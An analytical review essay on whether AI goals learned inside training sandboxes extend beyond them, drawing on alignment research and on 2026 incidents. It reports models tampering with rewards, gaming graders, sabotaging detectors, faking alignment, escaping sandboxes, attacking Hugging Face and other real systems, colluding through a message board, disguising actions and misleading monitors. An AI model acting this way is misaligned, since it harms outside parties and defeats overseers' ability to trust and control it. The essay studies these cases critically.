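The odds between two goals before training matter most when the training episodes don't distinguish them. If goals without limits are simpler to represent, as Ngo and colleagues suggest, these odds may favour them. How strongly the odds favour them depends on why training favours simplicity.

Training might favour a simple goal because it leaves more parameters free for other work, but Carlsmith estimates that the saving would be tiny. If a network already knows 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, aiming at a simpler concept saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion. Carlsmith was comparing one goal with another, but a time limit is also a concept that the network can pick out, so adding one should take similarly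 few parameters. Simplicity therefore hardly favours a goal without a time limit.

Training might also favour simple goals because most random settings of a network's parameters produce simple behaviour. Carlsmith discusses a theorem in which the upper bound on the chance of getting a particular function halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. If the actual chance fell that fast, adding a time limit that took ten bits to describe would make a goal 1,024 times less likely. Carlsmith has not examined the theorem closely and suspects it may have little bearing on real networks, though he finds experiments on the same question more convincing.

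Odds as high as 1,024 to one in favour of keepers would not last long if the developers could test for them. If each added episode shifted the odds towards finishers by a factor of 1.5, as in the worked example, finishers would become more likely than keepers after 18 episodes. A strong preference for simplicity matters most if developers never add such episodes or if the keepers are strategic.

It is also uncertain which goal is simpler. "Make the tests pass" refers only to things in the sandbox, while "make the program useful to whoever runs it" refers to people the model has never met. The wider goal would be harder to represent for a network that knew nothing of the world outside the sandbox. Carlsmith also finds it hard to believe that training on gold coins would produce systems that try to maximize hydrogen, which is what should happen if training favored the simplest goal and "maximize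 hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term one.

### Ever smaller doubts

A system with a modest goal might still expand its efforts without end because it can never be sure that it has succeeded. Yudkowsky gives the standard example in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk. A robot must fill one cauldron, and its goal assigns 1 to a full cauldron and 0 to an empty one. The robot can always make it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, so it keeps pouring. If someone tries to switch it off, it may build other robots to keep the cauldron full.

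The effect depends on extra effort carrying no penalty. Suppose the robot starts with a 10 per cent doubt and each check halves it. The first check adds 5 points to the probability of success, the next 2.5, then 1.25 and 0.625. If each check carries a penalty equal to losing 1 point of probability, the robot makes three checks and stops. Without a penalty, it never stops. Most sandboxes limit time or computing power, and a developer can penalize the use of both, so training often puts some pressure on the robot to stop. That pressure helps only if the robot's learned goal includes a penalty for extra effort. A robot that stopped in training only because it ran out of time might continue when it has more.

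Ngo and colleagues also report Yudkowsky's argument that agents will have more consistent preferences as they become more rational, and that consistent preferences rule out goals of limited scope. Yudkowsky's talk illustrates inconsistent preferences with a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who could therefore pay for taxi rides in circles forever.

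But consistency restricts only how preferences fit together, not what they are about. In the earlier notation, suppose *U* depends only on what happens inside the setting *S*, which could be one sandbox during ten minutes. An agent that maximizes the expected value of *U* has consistent preferences. It may use resources far outside *S* to make success inside *S* more certain, but its goal stays local. A deadline also limits how long it has a reason to do so. A robot that wants the cauldron to be full at noon can do nothing for that goal after noon, even if it doubts that it succeeded.

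Alignment researchers have looked for a way to build systems that stop when they have done enough. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls this mild optimization. If someone asks a mild optimizer to paint one car pink, it paints that car and does not go on to cover the universe with pink cars. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* explains why the word "just" in "just paint the cars pink" is hard to specify. The system must not build another AI that paints far more cars, or paint everything in the world in case some of it counts as a car.

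### Rewards that cross from one episode to the next

An episode may be less isolated than its developers think. Carlsmith imagines an agent that chooses once a day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the agent that chooses the next day. Taking the point always earns the agent 1 more point that day, whether or not the previous agent gave it 10. But if every agent gives, each gets 10 points a day, compared with 1 if every agent takes.

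If training treats each day as a separate episode, it should teach the agent to take the point. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tested simple agents on a choice of this kind. Agents trained with policy gradients, a common method that strengthens actions according to the reward that follows, learned to take. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, learned to give almost 90 per cent of the time. An agent that has been giving tends to start its days with 10 points, and Q-learning can credit those points to giving.

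The paper distinguishes between an incentive being present, being revealed and being pursued. An incentive is present if a behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner that would adopt the behaviour given enough capacity and practice, and hidden from one that would not. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive through bad luck or lack of training. In population-based training, developers train many agents side by side and replace the worst with copies of the best. This outer loop compares agents on their results over many days, so it can reveal an incentive that each agent's own learning method hides. The researchers found that the outer loop favoured giving.

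Ngo and colleagues describe similar loops outside laboratories. A model's prediction can lead people to act in ways that make the prediction come true, and developers may then train on that behaviour. A model can also change its supervisors' beliefs, which last between episodes. These effects are small in most systems, but they are likely to grow as developers train more capable models on real tasks.

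Such loops widen what training rewards, so a goal that results from them is no wider than what was actually rewarded. Developers who don't know about the loop could easily think the goal had extended beyond its training. A sandbox that resets completely removes most of these loops, but developers still create an outer loop when they compare finished models and keep the one they like. Carlsmith considers the pressure from this selection much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent.

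### What a model has read before it enters the sandbox

Training on text weakens the idea of a sealed sandbox more directly, because a language model learns about the outside world before it receives its first reward. When it gets a reward for repairing a program, the update strengthens whatever produced the repair, which may include a general picture of an engineer who wants the software to work for its users. A goal learned this way could cover people outside the sandbox from the start.

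The text a model learns from can also widen a goal in undesirable ways, but it doesn't consistently favour wide goals. People write far more about today's weather and their own work than about the distant future, and many characters in the text want only their next meal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that learning from text still strongly influences models after further training, and predicts that this influence will shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning.

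An analysis from 2026 considers how this history would affect a system that wants reward for itself. Such a system might want only the reward it gets in the current episode, or the total reward of every copy that shares its weights. The analysis suggests that text may favour the wider version, because people refer to an AI system by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual. Developers may strengthen this when they train a consistent character. But the analysis also suggests that a model's sense of self is easy to change, so training could also narrow it.

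Whether training narrows a model's goal to the current episode depends on whether episodes can affect one another. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and in a separate episode the developers reward it for honestly reporting what it did. A model that cares only about the current episode will confess and take the reward. One that cares about later episodes may stay silent to keep the developers from removing the opportunity to cheat, and so earn less reward. Such interactions push a model towards the narrower goal or teach it to hide the wider one.

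Isolated sandboxes have the opposite effect, because a model in one neither gains nor loses reward by caring about the outside. Under this analysis, wider reward-seeking should survive more easily when episodes are kept apart. In the worked example, a developer who built only perfectly sealed episodes would never have run the additional episodes that separated keepers from finishers. Sealing a sandbox can therefore make it harder to train a local goal.

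For systems of the near future that do seek reward, the analysis gives these rough probabilities:

| Type of reward-seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| Wants reward only in the current episode | 55% |
| Wants reward in later episodes and does not protect that goal from training | 20% |
| Wants reward in later episodes and behaves well in training to protect that goal | 25% |

These estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and they apply only if a system seeks reward. The estimated odds that such a system has a goal extending beyond the episode are almost even, although no reward has ever depended on events outside the episode.

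The word "episode" can mislead. Redwood Research defines it as the set of actions that share a reward, which may be part of one conversation or span many. After deployment, when no rewards arrive, nobody can be sure what a model will treat as its current episode. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, seizing power could become a workable way to get a high reward, even if its goal had looked narrow. It may also act as though it were still in training. One commenter on the behavioral selection model thinks that goals aimed at doing well in training will probably remain more limited in time and resources than the long-term goals of a system that only pretends to cooperate.

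*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motives that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. It also says that the behavioural selection model leaves out how a system might change its motives by thinking about them, which is how some people acquired their longest-term goals.

### Tasks about invented people

Developers might give an AI a goal about something that does not exist. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!* (2015). He imagines an extremely detailed model of a sealed room that contains a person with cancer, some medical equipment and enough supplies for a month. The AI's preferences concern only what happens in this imaginary room. It chooses instructions for the equipment that leave the imaginary patient alive and without cancer, and people then study its method and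 adapt it to real patients.

Armstrong expects the AI to kill the patient at first, because some flaw in the definition of "alive and not having cancer" will allow it. The developers can then correct the definition and run the room again, since nothing real has happened. He also thinks the AI would have no reason to hide tricks in its answer, because no trick could improve anything it cares about. This approach lets people learn from their mistakes, so they don't have to get everything right in advance.

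One commenter objects that the real world affects the imaginary one. The developers keep giving the patient cancer, so the AI might decide that the only lasting cure is to stop them. Another compares this case to an AI that plays an online shooting game and wants only to win. It could find out its opponents' real names and unsettle them with embarrassing facts from their childhoods.

A defender of the proposal answers that such an AI is connected to the real game, whereas the proposed AI plans inside a fixed mathematical description, like a program that looks for the shortest path through a maze. In the notation for goals, the proposed AI's *U* depends on a mathematical object, and no event in any computer can change what is true of that object.

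This defence works if people can write the goal directly into the system, but gradient descent gives them less control. A learner that earned rewards for curing the patient might come to want a cure in the mathematical room, a record of the cure on the real computer, or a high score from the people who check. In every training episode where the computer works normally, achieving one of these goals achieves all three. The proposal therefore has the same problem as the finishers and keepers, unless its developers add episodes in which the record doesn't match the room.

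Critics also ask whether a system that cannot revise its picture of the world could invent anything. One thinks it would at best use the tools in its simulated room very well. Others reply that a sufficiently complete simulation would let it design new molecules or machines, since human inventors also have only the same few kinds of particle to work with. Armstrong himself worries about the quality of the simulation. A nearly perfect model of a human body would probably require a complete simulation of a brain, and he considers the use of cruder models an unsolved problem. Simulating a complete brain could also be morally wrong, because the patient might be conscious and the system would then be experimenting on someone in pain.

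In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell, who defended the human record as a success for evolution, proposes using invented worlds to test whether AI agents care about others. The agents would grow up in simulated societies without knowing that their world is simulated. People would watch them and rate how much each agent cares about the others, but keep the ratings out of the simulation so that the agents can't learn to please the judges. In one final test, an agent that has gained great power can either give up its own life to bring all the others back to life, or rule the world alone.

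Armstrong warns against trusting an AI in reality because it behaved well in a simulation. His invented room is meant to confine an AI's goal to the room, while Cannell's simulated worlds are meant to predict what the AI will do outside them. The prediction also depends on the agents not suspecting that they are in a simulation. Cannell would withhold even the ideas they would need to suspect this, which rules out training them on ordinary human writing, since people have written a great deal about simulated worlds.

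### Players inside their games

People often take on sandboxed goals. A chess player wants to trap the opponent's king, but only during the game. The philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner could reach the finishing line sooner by cutting across the field, but wants to get there by running round the track. The limits are part of the goal, and most players keep to them.

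This shows that a capable mind can pursue a local goal hard without carrying it into other settings, but players have some advantages over a model in training. They know they are playing, they have other goals to return to, and other people taught them to respect the rules. A model that learns only from the score is not separately taught to stay on the track. If nobody can cut across the field during training, "finish first" and "finish first by running round the track" earn the same reward.

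Some players do cheat. Major League Baseball found that in 2017 the Houston Astros had used a camera to read the opposing catcher's signals, and that players had banged on a rubbish bin to tell the batter which pitch to expect. They broke the rules to win, and winning brought large rewards outside the game, in money and fame.

In a laboratory game, the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi asked participants to roll a die in private and report the result. Each participant earned the reported number in Swiss francs, except that a six earned nothing. From the pattern of reports, the researchers estimated that about 39 per cent of people were completely honest and about 20 per cent lied to get the largest possible payment. The others seem to have lied a little or not at all, depending on the roll. Everyone faced the same rules and payments, so the differences in honesty must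 have come from the participants themselves.

Cheating by itself is poor evidence of a wide goal. A program that rewrites its tests in order to pass has abandoned the intended method, but it may have no goal beyond passing. Better evidence would be a player who keeps pursuing the game's aim after the game has ended. Some chess players do something close to this. They begin by enjoying their own victories and end up teaching children, preserving records of old matches and leaving money for tournaments they will never see. Their early rewards all came from games they played themselves, but their goal has come to include the future of chess. Few players go that far, and those who do usually belong to a club or tradition that honours such work.

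## What AI systems have done outside their training environments

Rewards inside a sandbox don't determine the scope of a model's goal, so evidence about scope has to come from what trained systems do elsewhere. A system that behaves badly in a new setting may have learned a different goal from the one its developers intended, may be pursuing its assigned task by means that reach further than anyone expected, or may have a goal that concerns the outside world itself. *U*, the value that the goal assigns to a history of the world, depends on facts outside the training environment only in the last case.

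As with people, a good sign of a system's goals is what it does when outside events can no longer help with its own task. An agent that breaks into a server, copies an answer and stops was probably using the server only as a means to complete its task. But if an agent gives up its own chance of success to help systems in other sandboxes, its goal seems to include their success.

### Useless keys

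Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave an early demonstration of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they trained an agent in simple mazes with keys and locked chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that picked up every key did well. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

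The keys had been a reliable cue to reward while they were scarce, much as sweetness was a cue to energy. The agent had learned a different goal from the intended one, but that goal still concerned only objects in its maze.

In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of each game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made this mistake much rarer. That fits the worked example of finishers and keepers, in which a few episodes that separated two goals had more effect than a million that did not.

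### From flattery to tampering with rewards

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a language model that had learned mild ways of gaming its rewards would go on to worse ones. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model on a sequence of tasks that each offered a way to cheat. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave it access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward, which it had never had in training.

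The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the evidence in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate would have produced about 137 attempts in that many trials, so chance can't explain the difference. Training the first model not to flatter users substantially reduced the tampering but did not end it.

The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the models that they were in training, and given them a hidden place to write plans. Even then, tampering was rare. The result shows that a habit of gaming rewards can carry over to new situations, and that a model can manipulate the training process itself to get reward. It does not show that the models had goals beyond the trial, since a higher reward in that trial is enough to explain the tampering.

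### Insecure code and bad character

Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. They then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and some of these said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to those questions.

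The same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended less on the code than on what writing it implied about the assistant. Researchers at OpenAI later found patterns of activity inside the network that work like characters, and traced much of the effect to one they called a "toxic persona". Training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the change.

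This is a large extension across situations, from programming to dinner parties and politics, but it is weaker evidence of extension in space or time. A model that recommends AI rule in a conversation has described a goal about the whole world but hasn't taken any step towards it. The training text also contains many villains who talk this way, so the description can be explained without a new goal.

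### Cheating in real training environments

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers studied the same kind of spread in conditions closer to commercial training. They focused on reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments.

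The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear aligned. When they had it work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of trials.

The sabotage looks more like a wide goal than anything in the earlier experiments does. A weaker detector earned the model no reward in that episode and could only make a difference later, when people used the tool on other models. However, the model may have been playing the part of an untrustworthy AI, as Betley's model seems to have done. The best evidence for this comes from a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The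 model then cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewards favoured the same acts with or without this instruction, but the instruction changed what those acts implied about the model.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread and the remedy in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs for each condition. Making the environment harder to cheat in also reduced the misbehaviour. Training on synthetic documents, meant to implant a belief that would stop the spread, did not work. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had acquired the belief, but cheating still made its behaviour worse in other situations. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the environment's design.

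Cheating learned on one task can also carry over to others. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with loopholes, built by a team led by Pin-Yu Chen. In one, models graded their own answers and the researchers seldom checked, so the models learned to report that they were right whether or not they were. In another, harmful requests came in a different style when they were tests, and the models learned to behave safely only when requests were in that style. Models that had learned to exploit one loophole found others more quickly, and a model trained on the output of a cheating model also cheated more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the general pattern "portable proxy optimization".

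A method or a habit carries over from training to new tasks. A model that looks for loopholes in every new task resembles a person who enjoys sweeteners, sweet wine and ice cream. The drive operates in many situations, but each time it applies only to the task at hand.

### A model trained on eighty flawed environments

Anthropic ran a more direct test after several of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real environments. Models had cheated in some of these during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that the others allowed cheating. The researchers then put the model in imaginary scenarios, some based on that summer's security incidents, where another language model made up the results of every action.

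*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues, describes a model that, after training, broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The model never attacked anything without authorisation before this training, which makes reward hacking a plausible cause. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree.

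Anthropic describes the result as a strong motivation to score well, combined with a willingness to cause harm to get a high score. This differs from the intended goal, since a developer wants the work done and not just a good score. The motivation can also lead to actions with effects well beyond the task, though none of the reported actions required the model to care what happened to the companies or about anything after it was scored.

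The training of an earlier Claude model in February 2026 shows how such goals can start with small habits. In some environments the prompt mentioned a reviewer, and the model learned to write notes to the reviewer in its code. It then wrote these notes on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to its answers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Natural selection could not go back and change the conditions that gave people a liking for sugar, but Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training.

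In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for reward hacks, broken tasks or other faults. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, so flawed environments stayed in use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack arose from tests in which each agent had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were meant to work alone in sandboxes without internet access, and they ran under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

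The agents reached the internet and used an internal software service as a message board. They then broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, more than a week after the break-in began.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They kept going because some had read about the test online and concluded that the scorer also checked whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

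METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. She had expected to find them stealing answers. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised one of its actions in the record. These disguises were also aimed at the scorer, although they could have misled human readers.

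So far, the agent's goal is narrow, though it used far-reaching means to pursue it. An agent that wanted only a good score on its current task would have had a reason to do everything described above, given its mistaken belief about the scorer. The man in Norway who orders sugar also pursues a narrow goal by far-reaching means, but his order harms no one.

Some of the agents' conduct does not fit that description. Cotra reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Some risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something, and several of those ended their runs early as a result. Others helped their "peers" or improved the abilities of the "swarm" when this did not help with their own task. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped reasoning about their assigned task and were gaining access and gathering information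 for the group.

An agent that sacrifices its own score to help agents in other sandboxes has a goal that extends beyond its own sandbox. This is the clearest case of a wider goal in any of these results. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams on a shared task, and it thinks the unauthorised communication began as a carry-over from that training. If so, the agents may have treated all the separate tests as one joint project. Helping may also have been a trade, since agents offered their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere, but that does little to explain the behaviour of an agent whose run ends once it has helped.

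The message board probably contributed as well, because it let the agents teach one another. They read requests, appeals to the group and calls for sacrifice, which stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had finished. New agents could therefore take up goals that would otherwise have ended with a run. OpenAI erased the first board when it rebuilt the service in early July, but agents created another within days.

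The group's projects were mostly about beating one test, and nobody has reported that the agents formed plans about human society or about what would happen after the tests ended. Their goal had widened to include care for similar agents working on the same kind of task, a narrower concern than that of a person who endows a prize for future generations.

Some of this behaviour had already appeared during training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased during such a run. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. Because the sandboxes leaked, training had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching outside them, and to that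 extent the agents were doing what training had taught them.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's incidents came from similar tests but did not involve groups. The company's review, published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each case, the prompt said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

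In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as an explanation, then changed its mind. The researchers restarted the model from points partway through the episode and varied what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

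Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a task. It found no sign of coordination, attempts to evade oversight or "goals beyond the assigned task". If this is right, the models in all four cases went further in pursuit of their assigned tasks but did not pursue wider goals. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, but the finding about goals rests mainly on what the models wrote while working, and models do not always write down what influences them. Analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements didn't match its internal state.

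In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

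Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) reports that Claude was collecting public figures for an internal statistics project when it obtained vote totals that the state of Georgia normally charges for. Nobody had asked it to get around the charge. It did not touch individual voters' records or change anything, and the statistics project is enough to explain why it collected the numbers.

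IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports a more sinister-sounding case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. A model that fills in forms would do this simply because the form had a box for information about the case and a button to submit it, whereas a person might want to mislead the investigation or get attention. The tip could still have wasted detectives' time.

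Anthropic describes most of the October cases as persistence, meaning that the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The company thinks that clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions could have prevented some of them. That remedy makes sense for a model that is trying to finish its work and doesn't know the limits or doesn't give them weight, but it would be an odd one for a model pursuing its own aims in the outside world.

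These tests are better at detecting far-reaching actions than wide goals. An agent that steals data leaves a trace, but a model that cares about the distant future may have nothing useful to do about it during a ten-hour security exercise, and so may behave exactly like one that does not care. Most of these records show no sign of wider goals, which is some evidence that such goals are uncommon, but the tests would miss a model that was waiting to pursue one.

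### Carlsmith on alien motives

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), published before any of the 2026 incidents, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that training produces a tangle of strange drives that will lead to catastrophe once a system becomes powerful. Carlsmith grants that the drives may be strange but doubts that this has to be fatal. Strange drives would be a problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, because even a small flaw in its goals would then matter enormously. He thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions in safe ways instead of building systems like that.

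For that purpose, the motives that matter most are those that make a system reject chances to act against its overseers. These motives apply to actions, like a person's refusal to steal, and do not require the system to want the same future as we do. They also need not work as human motives do, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the system actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to programs that classify images, which make mistakes no person would make, particularly on images altered to fool them, but are still reliable enough for many practical uses.

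He lists several weaknesses himself. A system with a long-term goal may look for the nearest harmful plan that its scruples don't forbid. A system may also pretend to have the right motives, and strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

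The record supports one part of his reply. Most of the systems described here did not pursue long-term outcomes, so current training doesn't seem to produce by default the kind of agent in which strange motives would be most dangerous. The systems' motives were also fairly familiar, such as wanting to pass a test, reading the evidence in one's own favour and helping teammates cheat. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of how a system with truly inhuman drives would behave.

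Some systems did refuse in the way he has in mind. Some OpenAI agents read the message board, called what they saw unethical and left. One of Anthropic's internal models stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

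Still, the refusals were unreliable on the inputs where they mattered. When Anthropic reran its internal model from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so its decision to stop may have been luck. One OpenAI agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this for permission. Image classifiers fail mostly on pictures designed to fool them, but in a group of agents, ordinary messages can cause similar failures without anyone intending it.

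The standard is harder to meet when there are many agents. Suppose 1,200 agents each get one chance to start an attack, they decide independently, and one willing agent is enough.

| Chance that one agent refuses | Chance that all 1,200 refuse |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 1 in 170,000 |
| 99.9% | 30% |
| 99.99% | 89% |

Real agents do not decide independently. A willing agent can persuade others, as the one that posted "GO" did, and a reluctant one can hold the others back. In one exchange, an agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and a reply on the board rejected the idea. Even so, the table shows why a level of reliability that would be admirable in a person can be inadequate in a system that runs in thousands of copies.

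The setting also affected the outcome more than motives did. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Newer models did better too. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The successors did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to say how they would behave in a real one.

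Mythos 5's case is the most difficult for Carlsmith's reply, because a rule against harming real systems doesn't protect them if the model persuades itself that they aren't real. The model can follow a sound rule while its goal of finishing the task biases its judgment about what is real. The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which accepted the model's claims about a simulation and would not have raised an alarm.
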